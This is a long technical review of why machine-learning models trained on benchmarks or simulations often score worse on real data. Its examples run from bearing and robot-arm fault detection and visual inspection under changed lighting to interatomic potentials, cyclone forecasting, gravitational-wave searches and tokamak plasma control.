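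Some published results are better than this. Lessmeier and colleagues reported 98.3% accuracy on the Paderborn data when they introduced it, apparently with a strict split by bearing, and two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. Their own figures may not be the best achievable on these data, but a developer should want to see the higher figures replicated before relying on them.

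### The number of distinct bearings

More recordings of the same bearings do not make up for a shortage of bearings. In the Ottawa data, Vieira and colleagues trained on one, two, three or four of the five bearings for each fault type and adjusted the number of passes through the data to keep the total number of samples about the same. For example, 36 recordings shown 600 times and 24 recordings shown 900 times both give 21,600 samples. AUROC on unseen bearings rose with the number of training bearings. The other three data sets showed the same trend, although the Case Western data allowed only two settings.

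An Ottawa test set contains up to 240 one-second segments, but they come from 24 recordings of only eight bearings, so a developer who treats them as 240 independent cases will be much too confident in the result. The earlier margin of 2.5 percentage points for 300 inspections assumed 300 different bearings.

### From unseen bearings to a particular plant

Re-analysis of this kind changes the test but keeps the model and the rig the same, so it can show that a score is inflated. It does not show that the method is bad. A network that scored 100% on a test with data leakage might still be the best detector available, although the score is not evidence for that.

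A split by bearing also does not predict performance in a given plant, since the unseen bearings still ran on the same rig. Leakage can even survive the split. Vieira and colleagues point out that a model can learn interference that happens to appear in every faulty recording but in none of the healthy ones. Both problems are reasons to expect a lower score in the plant, but a company with recordings from several hundred bearings could train on far more variety than the Paderborn data offer and might score above 0.796.

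A plant with its own data can choose a split closer to how it will use the detector. Many plants do not record which bearing is which. For these, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor or, preferably, by groups of neighbouring sensors, since each sensor also picks up vibration from nearby bearings. If the detector will go onto new machines, the plant should hold back whole machines for testing. This is a harder test, and results from detectors trained on simulated faults give some idea of how much harder.

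### Different cleaning in training and use

A developer may split the data correctly and still get a misleading score because of how the test data were cleaned. Nevin, Lees and Groth (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines on regression models*, trained over 6,000 models to measure the effect of cleaning training and test data differently. One set of models predicted people's ages from US census records and another predicted Airbnb rental prices, so the data were not industrial.

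They split each data set 20 times and cleaned the training and test parts independently. For Airbnb, they combined seven ways of handling missing values, seven of handling outliers and two of handling duplicates, giving 98 cleaning procedures. They trained three types of tree-based model on every cleaned version of the training data and tested each model on every cleaned version of the test data. They measured performance with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of always predicting the average.

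How the test data was cleaned often affected scores more than how the training data was cleaned. The clearest case was gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. These models' lowest score on the 14 Airbnb test versions with incomplete rows deleted was higher than their highest score on the 84 versions with missing values filled in by estimates. A developer could therefore raise the reported score considerably just by cleaning the test data differently.

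A better test score that comes from cleaning the data may be worthless in use. About a fifth of the Airbnb rows had missing values, and deleting them removes those cases from the test, but a plant cannot stop monitoring a pump because one of its sensors dropped out. Some of the cleaning procedures also replaced extreme prices with an average, even though price was what the models had to predict. Deleting rows does not always improve scores, however, as all the models did worst on the version of the census data with deleted rows.

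The most damaging mismatch between how the training and test data were cleaned also appeared in the census data. One procedure put missing entries in a separate category, "MISSING". On test data cleaned this way, models trained with the same category did much better than models trained on data where incomplete rows were deleted or gaps were filled with the most common value. This is probably because the training data for the weaker models didn't contain the category. Something similar could happen if a plant's archive starts recording a "sensor offline" code after the model has been trained.

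Other mismatches did not hurt performance, and some appeared to help. For random forests on the Airbnb data, the best training procedure differed from the test procedure in 93 of 98 cases, and Nevin and colleagues found the advantage statistically significant in 87. This probably overstates the benefit, because they used the same results to pick the best of 98 procedures and to test its advantage. Some of the benefit may be real, since only six training procedures were ever the best. For gradient boosting, the advantage was not significant.

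If a plant filters its sensor logs, applying the same filter in training and in live use is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee the best model. Testing the model on data cleaned in several plausible ways, including the way the live system will clean it, would be more informative.

### Changed lighting in visual inspection

Automated visual inspection of products has a similar problem. Public benchmarks favour ideal imaging conditions, which makes models look more widely applicable than they are. *ISP-AD*, a data set of screen-printing defects that includes real ones from a factory floor, was a response to this. Scores on the older benchmarks have also become too close together to be useful. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025), Heckler-Kram and colleagues note that the leading models often differ by less than one percentage point.

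Their replacement, MVTec AD 2, covers eight inspection tasks, including transparent and reflective objects. It includes photographs of each scene under at least four kinds of lighting: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources. A public server holds the exact outlines of the defects in the test images and scores the results, so developers cannot choose a convenient split as they can with the bearing data.

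The usual score for locating defects is AU-PRO. It measures how much of each defective region a model marks, averaged over thresholds that keep the share of wrongly marked pixels at or below a limit, here 5%. According to *SuperAD* (2025), an entry in a competition based on the benchmark, the existing model MSFlow had a 51.1% lower AU-PRO on the test set with mixed lighting than on the set with regular lighting.

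More recent results suggest that the loss in performance depends on the model and the type of lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of a newer model, one that compares each part of an image with a single prototype of normal appearance and one that uses six. The table shows how scores changed from those under regular lighting, in percentage points. Image AUROC measures how well the model separates defective products from sound ones.

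| Lighting | Image AUROC, one prototype | Image AUROC, six prototypes | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 1 | −5.07 | −1.72 | −4.28 | −9.26 |
| Shift 2 | −0.24 | −0.15 | +0.46 | −3.40 |
| Shift 3 | −6.72 | −2.53 | −1.43 | −5.90 |

The version with six prototypes was better at still recognising defective products when the lighting changed, but it lost more of its ability to locate the defect. A factory that only needs to reject bad parts might choose a different version from a factory that needs to repair them. The individual numbers are noisy because they come from a single training run with only 4 to 12 normal images for each object and lighting condition. The same label can also mean a different lighting change for different objects. The numbers come from the public test images, so they are not directly comparable with the MSFlow result.

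*Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) offers a more systematic test, with ten programmed lighting conditions and 120 images of each specimen from various angles. Controlled changes like these can show which kinds of lighting a model cannot handle, but not how often those kinds of lighting occur on a particular production line.

The INP-Former comparison may also understate the practical problem, because it calculates each test score within a single lighting condition. As with the altered cooling on ships, if a brighter lamp raised every product's anomaly score equally, image AUROC would stay the same, but a factory that kept its old alarm threshold would start rejecting good parts.

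## Training fault detectors in simulation and testing them on real machines

A plant with no recordings of a failure could simulate faults, train a detector on them and install it on the real machine. Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *FactoryNet* with two industrial robot arms, the small UR3 and the larger KUKA KR10. A model trained on their simulations could identify which stage of a task the robot was carrying out, but usually not whether something had gone wrong.

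### The FactoryNet recordings

FactoryNet contains 56,591 task executions, each a recording of a machine doing a job from start to finish. About 41,700 come from a simulator and 14,800 from real machines. The team recorded about 10,700 of the real ones in its own laboratory and staged faults in 72% of those, for example by bolting weights to the robot arm, putting layers of towels under its base or rubbing chalk on a peg it had to insert.

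Petersen and colleagues sort every signal into one of four roles. Setpoint is the command, such as a joint's target position. Effort is what the motors put in, such as current. Feedback is the measured result, and context covers conditions such as the mass of the load. If a robot picks up a box that is too heavy, its controller increases the motor current to keep the arm on its path, so effort changes a good deal while feedback stays close to the setpoint.

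In every simulated execution, a robot picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The simulator randomly varied the object's mass and friction and the robot's speed, and added six kinds of fault, including collisions and a gripper that lets go. The team fitted the simulated motion of both arms to real healthy recordings, so even the simulator they call uncalibrated was fitted to healthy motion, though not to any fault.

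### Recognising the stage of a task

In one test, a model had to recognise the stage of the robot's pick-and-place cycle, such as closing the gripper or moving across. Petersen and colleagues compared its score with that of a model trained on labelled recordings from the same real robot, which they used as a real-data ceiling. They scored only the seven stages that lasted long enough to classify.

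In recording sessions that contained all seven stages, the simulation-trained model reached 76% of the ceiling on the UR3 and 67% on the KR10. Across all sessions, it reached 68% and 66%, respectively. These percentages slightly overstate what the model learned, because random guessing among seven stages would be right one time in seven. Still, the model learned something useful without any labelled real data.

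Recordings from the other real robot were a worse substitute than simulated data. With similar amounts of training data, a model trained on simulated arms of both makes had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.41 on each real robot. A model trained on the other real robot scored 0.23 on the UR3 and 0.15 on the KR10. This may be because the simulated arms differed in size and speed, while each real robot ran its own program. The KR10's cycle lasted 26.5 seconds, compared with 16 for the UR3, and it carried its load about twice as far. If so, variety in the training data mattered more here than whether the data were real.

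### Detecting faults

In the other test, a model had to tell faulty executions from healthy ones, and training in the uncalibrated simulator did not produce detectors that measurably beat chance (an AUROC of 0.5). A detector trained on the simulated UR3 had an AUROC of 0.49 on the real one, and the KR10 equivalent had 0.50. The team also tried combinations of simulated arms, but every confidence interval included 0.5.

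The simulated faults were learnable. A detector trained on four simulated arms and tested on a fifth reached 89–98% of its ceiling when the fifth arm came from the same manufacturer as the UR3. When the fifth arm was a KR10, the detector was not much better than chance, so changing manufacturer hurt detection even when training and testing were both done in simulation.

Aligning simulated features with real ones did not make the fault detector work on real robots. CORAL, which matches the correlations between features, provides the clearest evidence. Before alignment, a classifier could perfectly distinguish simulated features from real ones. Afterwards, its performance was close to chance, but the fault detector's AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.52. This agrees with the theory that making two distributions similar does not ensure that their labels match. Domain-adversarial training also failed,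 but this is weaker evidence because it did not align the features.

The choice of signals explains part of the poor result. These detectors mostly used the position and velocity of the robot's tool. In one UR3 session, a detector trained on real faults scored 0.65 with those signals, compared with 0.87 when it used motor current and joint tracking error (the difference between commanded and measured joint position). Even a detector trained in an excellent simulator might therefore have performed poorly on the UR3 with tool motion alone.

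Detectors trained on real data also did poorly on fault types they had not seen. On one UR3 session, those trained on other real sessions scored 0.41–0.53 for such faults. They seem to have learned the signs of particular faults rather than how to recognise abnormal behaviour in general. A detector trained on simulated collisions therefore cannot be relied on to notice a loose mounting.

### Calibrating the simulator to one fault

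Petersen and colleagues then calibrated the simulated UR3 to a single fault, a box weighing 1.2 kg instead of 0.6 kg. Among other changes, they entered the true masses, corrected how the controller compensated for the load and copied small delays in the real robot's response. A detector trained only on the calibrated simulation recognised the heavy box from real motor current with an AUROC of 0.91–0.98, up from 0.61 before calibration.

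Joint tracking error was harder to simulate. AUROC stayed at 0.59–0.67 until the simulator also reproduced the irregular timing of the real data logger, then rose to 0.76–0.79. A detector trained on real examples of the fault reached 0.94.

This result covers one fault on one robot, and the team used all the real recordings of that fault to fit part of the controller model, so the test recordings had already influenced the simulator. A plant would also gain little from calibrating this way, because anyone with such recordings can train a detector directly on them. A detector trained that way scored 0.99–1.00 on motor current.

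The detector trained with the calibrated simulator did not work on the KR10, where its AUROC for detecting an extra-weight fault from motor current was 0.42. That was a poor test because the faulty runs were also slower than the healthy ones. The extra weight also shifted the current in opposite directions on the UR3 and the KR10, and a detector trained on real UR3 faults did no better.

A smaller experiment may be more relevant to plants without fault recordings. The team used only healthy recordings to fit a linear model of how load affects the UR3, then generated training examples from it. The resulting detector scored 0.90 in tracking error, better than the detector trained on data from the full simulator, though this is only one result on the same fault.

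### Why faults may transfer worse than task stages

Petersen and colleagues propose that task stages transfer because they appear in the commanded motion, which a simulator reproduces well. Faults appear mainly in effort, the actuation channel, which they think the simulator reproduces worst. Motor current depends on contact forces, friction and the manufacturer's proprietary control software, all of which their simulator only approximates.

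Their experiments on a separate set of real recordings support the claim about where faults appear. They trained models on 948 healthy runs of another robot to predict one group of signals from the commands, and treated a large prediction error as a sign of a fault. The average AUROC was 0.61 for predicting joint positions and velocities, 0.83 for motor torque, and 0.95 for torque-sensor readings. The team classes torque-sensor readings as feedback, so it would be more accurate to say that these faults appear in forces than in effort.

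The evidence that the simulator reproduces effort worst is weaker. An earlier comparison of 1,155 paired real and simulated runs found an average error of 13 mm in tool position and 0.83 amperes in motor current, but these errors cannot be ranked because their units differ. The main simulator's controller also mistakenly added the object's weight instead of compensating for it, and the team corrected this only for the calibration runs. Some of the improvement from 0.61 may therefore come from this correction. Because the team changed several components together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

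### Discarded faults and telltale recording days

The simulated faults are idealised. The generator discarded 5,138 faulty runs, about one in seven, because the fault left no measurable trace. A run was kept if it showed, for example, a peak torque more than 15% above the healthy range or a dropped object. This filter avoids labelling a signal "faulty" when it looks healthy in every respect. But it also removes mild faults that a sensitive detector might have learned to catch, which are often the ones a maintenance team would most like to find early.

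The real recordings have a problem similar to the leakage in bearing benchmarks. On the KR10, the calendar day alone predicted whether a run was faulty with an AUROC of 0.94. On the UR3, the recording program alone gave an AUROC of 0.75. A model could therefore score well by recognising the day, perhaps from small differences in current or timing. Petersen and colleagues sensibly tested within single sessions, but this left small test sets, with only 21 healthy runs in each half of the KR10 test session.

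Forgis AG paid for the whole project and maintains the data set, and nine of the data set's 14 listed creators are affiliated with the company. Forgis has a commercial interest in other developers adopting the data and its system of signal roles, so claims about that system's value need independent checks. The failure to detect faults is less likely to reflect this interest, because it makes the company's simulated data look less useful.

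### Studies that report successful transfer

Most published results are more encouraging. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies that used physical knowledge to improve models of machine health. Some methods put the physics into the training data, as simulated faults do, while others build it into the model or the learning algorithm. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional baselines, though the review couldn't count failed attempts that were never published. The reviewers also found too little evidence for some claims that physics overcomes the usual weaknesses of data-driven models, such as poor generalisation. Most methods were specific to one problem, often in batteries or bearings.

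Whether a result shows transfer from simulation depends partly on how much real fault data went into training and whether the test machine was new to the detector. *Global–focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis* (Ren, Gan and colleagues, 2025) moved detectors between operating conditions without using a simulator. *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained on both simulated and real bearing faults. *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (Ali, Khizhik and colleagues, 2025) added artificial fault signatures to real signals from healthy electric motors.

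| Study | Real fault data used | Training and test machines |
|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues, uncalibrated | None | Simulated arms, then a real arm |
| Petersen and colleagues, calibrated | None in training, but all recordings of the fault in calibration | Simulated UR3, then the real UR3 |
| Ren and colleagues | All source faults with labels, plus target faults without labels | Same rig under different conditions |
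| Wang and colleagues | 45% of fault examples by default | Same data set; other machines only with a newly trained classifier |
| Ali and colleagues | None | Same type of motor; retrained for a second type |

Ren and colleagues trained one network to extract signs of a fault and another to absorb noise and features specific to the operating condition. When they added artificial noise about six times as powerful as the signal, accuracy averaged 88.5% on the Case Western data, 85.0% on a Korean data set and 78.4% on the Paderborn data. The next best method reached 82.4% on the Case Western data.

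These are good results for severe noise, but the noise had the same strength in training and testing. The Case Western test also split the data by load, so the network could score well by recognising individual bearings. Each class was equally common at both loads, so the test avoided the difficulty feature alignment has when some faults are more common in one dataset than the other. A plant where nearly every machine is healthy would be a much harder test.

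Wang and colleagues simulated three kinds of bearing fault with a digital twin, a physics-based model of the machine. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, then shifted and scaled the simulated features to match real ones. It was also rewarded for keeping the fault types apart. On data from bearings run until they failed, the complete method was 90.5% accurate, compared with 82.0% for a version with a fixed alignment method.

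All the healthy training examples were real, as were 45% of the fault examples. When the team reduced the real share of the faults to 10%, accuracy fell to 81.7%, and the detector misclassified many faults as healthy operation. They report no model trained on the real examples alone, so the results do not show how much the simulation added. They also cut the recordings into overlapping pieces, with neighbours sharing three-quarters of their data. They do not say whether they kept each bearing's data on one side of the train-test split, so leakage could have raised all of these scores.

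The claim of transfer to other machines also needs care, because Wang and colleagues kept the trained network fixed but fitted a new classifier to labelled data from each new machine. This gave 92.8% accuracy on the Case Western data, compared with 89.1% for a network with random weights under the same procedure. On a slow, heavily loaded bearing at an industrial site, where the experimenters had machined the faults, the trained network reached 79.7% and the random one 74.4%. Training the network helped a little, but most of the accuracy came from labels on the new machine.

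Ali and colleagues come closest to a detector that a plant could build before anything fails. Some motor faults add peaks to the spectrum of the supply current at frequencies that an engineer can calculate. A broken rotor bar, for example, adds peaks 2sf above and below the supply frequency f, where s is the slip, the fraction by which the rotor lags behind the rotating magnetic field. With a 50 Hz supply and a slip of 0.073, the peaks are near 42.7 and 57.3 Hz. The team added peaks of random height and width near such frequencies to healthy recordings and trained a network to tell the altered spectra from the originals.

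On real recordings from a 1.5 kW motor, the network separated healthy from faulty signals with 100% accuracy. It distinguished healthy operation, broken rotor bars and winding short circuits with 85% accuracy. A network trained on real faults needed about 200 examples to match the first result, but only between 20 and 50 to match the second. When the motor ran without a load, the method could not tell the two faults apart.

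One likely reason for this success is that real healthy signals already contain the motor's noise and the sensor's quirks, so the physical model only has to supply the change that a fault makes. The linear model that Petersen and colleagues fitted to healthy UR3 runs may have worked well for the same reason. The approach depends on knowing how a fault changes the signal, so it would be much harder to apply to a worn bearing that spreads its vibration over a broad band of frequencies.

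Ali and colleagues also retrained the network for a 17 kW motor, using only that motor's healthy current. It classified every healthy one-second segment correctly and detected 95% of the faulty ones. But the team had only one recording of each condition, so the healthy test segments came from the same recording as the training data. A detector that flagged any current unlike that recording as a fault could pass this test, but it would raise false alarms when the healthy motor ran under a different load.

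## Scientific models trained on simulation and tested against measurement

The robot-arm simulator only approximated friction and contact forces. Physicists, chemists and meteorologists can often start from much better-tested equations and check a model's output against precise measurements. Models trained on their calculations have still made errors, for reasons that differ by field, although some of these errors took little work to correct.

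### Interatomic potentials and atoms far from equilibrium

To simulate how an ion moves through a battery material, a chemist needs the force on every atom at every step. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics, supplies these forces but is too slow for large systems. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a much faster substitute. It learns from DFT results to predict the total energy E as a sum of contributions from the atoms, each of which depends on the atom's neighbours. The force on atom i is then the downhill slope of the energy as its position r_i changes:

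E = Σ E_i, F_i = −∂E/∂r_i

A "universal" potential covers most of the periodic table. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three of them, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. Their training data came mainly from calculations that start with a plausible crystal and move its atoms until the energy reaches a minimum. Nearly all of the data therefore lies near energy minima, with few examples of the higher-energy arrangements that occur when an ion squeezes between its neighbours.

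All three potentials made the sides of energy valleys too shallow, an error that Deng and colleagues call softening. For 1,000 compounds outside the training data, they sampled states from simulations at 1,000 K to move the atoms away from equilibrium, then compared the predicted forces with DFT forces. A plot of predicted against DFT forces would have a slope of 1 if there were no systematic error, but the slope was lower for more than 90% of the compounds.

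Softening matters most when a small error in energy has a large effect. On 470 paths for magnesium ions, the average error in the energy barrier was 0.30 electronvolts for MACE and 0.49 for M3GNet, and most of the predicted barriers were too low. The hopping rate of ions depends exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature, predicting a barrier 0.30 electronvolts too low overestimates the rate by a factor of about 100,000. A battery researcher could therefore mistake a poor conductor for an excellent one.

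Because the error is systematic, a single scaling factor can correct much of it. Deng and colleagues multiplied CHGNet's energy by a constant c, which also multiplies every force by c, and fitted c to one high-energy arrangement of atoms in a lithium compound. They then tested the scaled model on other arrangements of the same compound.

| Version of CHGNet | Slope against DFT forces | Average force error (eV/Å) |
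|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.859 | 0.190 |
| One constant fitted to one extra calculation | 0.965 | 0.166 |
| All parameters retrained with ten extra calculations | Not given | 0.125 |

The constant nearly eliminated the softening but reduced the average error by only 13%, so most of the error was not systematic. Fine-tuning CHGNet on ten DFT calculations reduced the error by about a third. A potential trained from scratch would need far more data to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that most of what CHGNet learned in its original training was still useful. The correction applies to one material at a time, but ten DFT calculations are little extra work for a chemist who plans to simulate that material for weeks.

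### Potentials tested against experiment

Deng and colleagues used DFT as the reference throughout, so their results isolate the effect of the missing high-energy states but do not show whether DFT itself is right. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) compared six universal potentials with laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. They simulated each mineral for 50 picoseconds at its measured temperature and pressure. They counted a simulation as a failure if it broke down or a predicted property was wrong by more than 100%.

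The ORB and MatterSim potentials completed every simulation, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of them. MACE and SevenNet completed about 95% of simulations at extreme temperatures and pressures, but only about 75% for minerals with disordered structures, in which different elements share the same site. Such structures are common in nature but scarce in DFT data sets. Energy and force errors at the start of a simulation poorly predicted whether it would finish.

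The four stable potentials predicted density to within roughly 10%, whereas Mannan and colleagues put the acceptable error at 2–3%. Stiffness was harder to predict: most of the stable potentials had an average error of 20–25% on one of the easier elastic constants, and ORB was wrong by more than 80% on every elastic constant. Stiffness depends on how quickly the forces change as the crystal deforms. ORB predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, so it can produce smooth, stable simulations and still get this rate of change wrong.

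These errors combine two differences, one between the potential and DFT and one between DFT and the real mineral. For ten minerals, Mannan and colleagues found an average density error of 5.2% for the potentials and 2.5% for DFT on the same structures. DFT alone therefore accounts for most of the acceptable error, and a potential that reproduced it perfectly would be only just accurate enough. The remaining 2.7 points don't cleanly measure the potentials' own error, because the two kinds of error can partly cancel, and ten minerals are too few to establish a firm ratio.

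The potentials were clearly the main source of error in stiffness. The error in the shear modulus, which measures resistance to a change of shape, was 188.6% for calcite and −537.2% for lead, while the DFT errors were 2.0% and 14.7%. An error below −100% means that the predicted modulus was negative, which is impossible in a stable crystal. Multiplying the energy by a positive constant cannot change that sign, so this simple correction for softening has limits.

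Inconsistent physics in the training data causes some of the trouble. The calculations that produced the data apply an extra correction to certain metals, including iron and nickel, but only when oxygen or fluorine is present. A potential trained on them therefore learns two incompatible energy landscapes and must join them wherever an oxygen atom approaches the metal. More calculations of the same kind would repeat the inconsistency.

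Mannan and colleagues attribute the errors to what the training data represent and not to the modelling method. The influence of the training data is well supported, since bonds between pairs of elements that were common in training tended to be more accurate. Ruling out the modelling method seems too strong, however. According to Deng and colleagues, CHGNet and MACE learned from the same 1.58 million structures, yet one failed on most minerals and the other completed most of them.

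Training on more data made simulations more stable but not much more accurate. UMA, a potential trained on about 500 million structures, completed every density simulation. Its average density error was 5.3%, but its error for shear modulus was 77%. Mannan and colleagues recommend adding measured properties, such as elastic constants, to the training targets, but did not test this.

### Forecasting cyclones after removing the strongest ones

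The strongest tropical cyclones are rare in training data because they are rare in the world, whereas crystals out of equilibrium are rare there only because nobody calculated them. A weather model may therefore have to forecast a storm more intense than any it has learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* Their model, FourCastNet, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

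Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on several versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. From one version they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and amounted to a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed a random quarter of the full set while keeping all the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm.

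The results for Hurricane Lee in 2023 are typical. Almost all of the 255 forecasts by models whose training data included strong cyclones reached Category 5 intensity, defined here as a pressure below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for all five days. When Sun and colleagues started these models after a storm had passed the 988-hectopascal threshold, they again forecast weakening, apparently toward the intensities in their training data. A few forecasts for other storms did reach 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

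These are false negatives, and users cannot detect them from the forecast. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms as well as the others did. The control models did well with the same amount of data, so the amount of data was not the cause.

The models carried over some knowledge from other oceans. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic from the training data, then tested each model on Category 5 storms in that basin. Both versions forecast that every storm would intensify, and many of the forecast central pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, the model trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the one trained on everything. Its weaker results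 on the other 10 may reflect a shortage of examples, because the western Pacific supplied about half of the samples removed from the global version.

Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though the training data contained many with equally low pressure. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types. In the terms of the theory, the training data covered low pressure but not low pressure combined with a tropical cyclone's structure.

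Sun and colleagues did not test a remedy. As they point out, importance weighting cannot help when the training data contain no strong cyclones. Physical constraints may not be enough either. In a real cyclone, the inward pressure force balances the outward forces on the circulating air. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre whether or not the model was trained on strong cyclones, so the violation does not explain why only the version trained without them missed them.

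They consider it more promising to add strong storms generated by physical models. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show one way to do this by searching for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, that would make their weather model turn it towards the American coast as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal list training data among the possible uses, but a storm made this way is only as realistic as the model that produced it.

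Newer AI models forecast real cyclones well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from global weather analyses and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, the paper reports an average gain of at least a day over leading operational models, so that the model's four-day forecast, for example, is as accurate as their three-day forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined three other models on 178 cyclones. The two operational ones had a larger advantage over a leading physics-based system near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

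These results are consistent with the removal experiment, because most severe cyclones resemble earlier ones in the models' training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports the opposite ranking for weather that breaks records. A forecasting agency would therefore be wise to keep a physics-based model running, particularly for storms close to the historical extremes.

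### Gravitational-wave searches in real detector noise

Merging black holes emit gravitational waves, which detectors on Earth record as a faint signal in noise. General relativity predicts the signal's shape accurately, so simulated mergers make good training examples. The noise is harder to simulate. Besides the Gaussian noise that theorists usually assume, real detectors produce glitches, which are short disturbances that can look like a merger.

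*MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) reports a competition that compared six gravitational-wave search programs on simulated and recorded detector noise. Four of the programs relied on neural networks. The other two were the established searches PyCBC, which compares the data with a bank of predicted signals, and cWB, which looks for bursts of power that appear in both detectors. Two of the test sets had signals from the same distribution and differed only in their noise. One used simulated Gaussian noise whose spectrum varied over time, as it does in a real detector, and the other used noise recorded by the two LIGO detectors in 2019.

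The table gives each search's sensitive distance, in megaparsecs, when its threshold allows one false alarm a month. The sensitive distance is the radius of a sphere with the same volume as the region of space that the search effectively covers.

| Search | Simulated Gaussian noise | Real noise |
|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 1,577 | 1,544 |
| cWB | 1,252 | 1,229 |
| Jena network | 1,488 | 0 |
| Virgo-AUTh network | 1,241 | 1,092 |
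| MFCNN network | 356 | 650 |
| CNN-Coinc network | 402 | 0 |

The best network reached 94% of PyCBC's distance in simulated noise and 71% in real noise. The loss in detections is larger, because the number of detectable mergers depends on volume, and 71% of the distance gives only 35% of the volume. The Jena network nearly matched PyCBC in simulated noise but found nothing in real noise, because it scored glitches higher than any of the signals. The network's developers confirm in *Convolutional Neural Networks for signal detection in real LIGO data* (2024) that noise artefacts had contaminated its results.

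The competition did not cleanly test transfer from simulated to real noise, because all four networks had trained on real noise. The Jena network failed despite this training, perhaps because its design was too simple to represent glitches. The Virgo-AUTh team tested the transfer directly and found that a network trained on Gaussian noise did poorly on real noise, while one trained on real noise also worked on the Gaussian sets. The team gave no figures, but the result is consistent with the idea that real noise contains most of what a network can learn from Gaussian noise, plus the glitches.

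The 2022 ranking is now out of date. *Deep Residual Networks for Gravitational Wave Detection* (2022) describes AresGW, an improved version of the Virgo-AUTh network that outperformed standard configurations of the traditional searches in the same real noise. One improvement was training on the strongest signals first.

Nagarajan and Messenger (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, doubt that AresGW's win over PyCBC was fair. Lighter black holes produce longer signals, which do not fit into the short stretches of data that AresGW examines. AresGW therefore concentrates on heavy black holes, while PyCBC was searching the whole mass range. A narrower search can use a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms. Nagarajan and Messenger's own network, Sage, examines longer stretches and found about 11% more signals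 than PyCBC at one false alarm a month. They tested it themselves on simulated signals, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Nagarajan and Messenger also found that leaving glitches in the training data helped Sage reject new ones. Filtering them out, as companies filter pressure spikes from well data, would leave the network without examples from which to learn to treat glitches as noise.

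Networks have since worked on live data. *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Aframe, which ran during the detectors' fourth observing period and contributed to 23 public alerts. Template-based searches also found all 23, so Aframe added no new detections. The original version was competitive only for heavier black holes. The paper extends it to neutron stars, where its sensitivity on archived and mock data was comparable to that of template searches and it needed less computing.

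Aframe's training data combine simulated signals with real noise, much as Ali and colleagues added calculated fault signatures to recordings of healthy motors. To keep real mergers out of the noise, the team shifts one detector's recording by more than the time a gravitational wave takes to travel between the two sites. Real signals then no longer line up in both detectors, but every glitch remains. By repeating this with different shifts, the team gets years of realistic noise from months of recordings.

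Researchers can use the same technique to count false alarms. *A Search for Binary Black Hole Mergers in LIGO O1-O3 Data* (2025) used more than 100 years of shifted data to estimate the false-alarm rate of an ensemble of ten networks. The networks also searched data from the first three observing periods, and the only catalogued mergers they missed were faint overall, faint in one detector or low in mass. Few factories could test a fault detector this thoroughly, although recordings of several machines running normally might allow a similar test.

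### Plasma control in a tokamak

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. A controller must continually adjust the magnetic coils to control the plasma's position and shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues trained a policy for this task in a simulator and then used it to control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. This is one of the best-known successes of sim-to-real transfer outside robotics.

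This task is better suited to simulation than fault detection is. The policy mainly has to produce the right magnetic field, and physicists can accurately calculate the field produced by currents in coils of known shape and position. The policy also receives new measurements constantly, so it can correct some of the errors that come from training in an imperfect simulator. A five-day cyclone forecast receives no new measurements after it starts.

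But feedback did not remove every error. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, acknowledge that reinforcement learning had significant drawbacks compared with conventional controllers. The plasma could settle slightly off target, and learning each new task took a long time. They changed the policy's design and training to reduce both problems, and experiments on TCV confirmed the improvements they had found in simulation.

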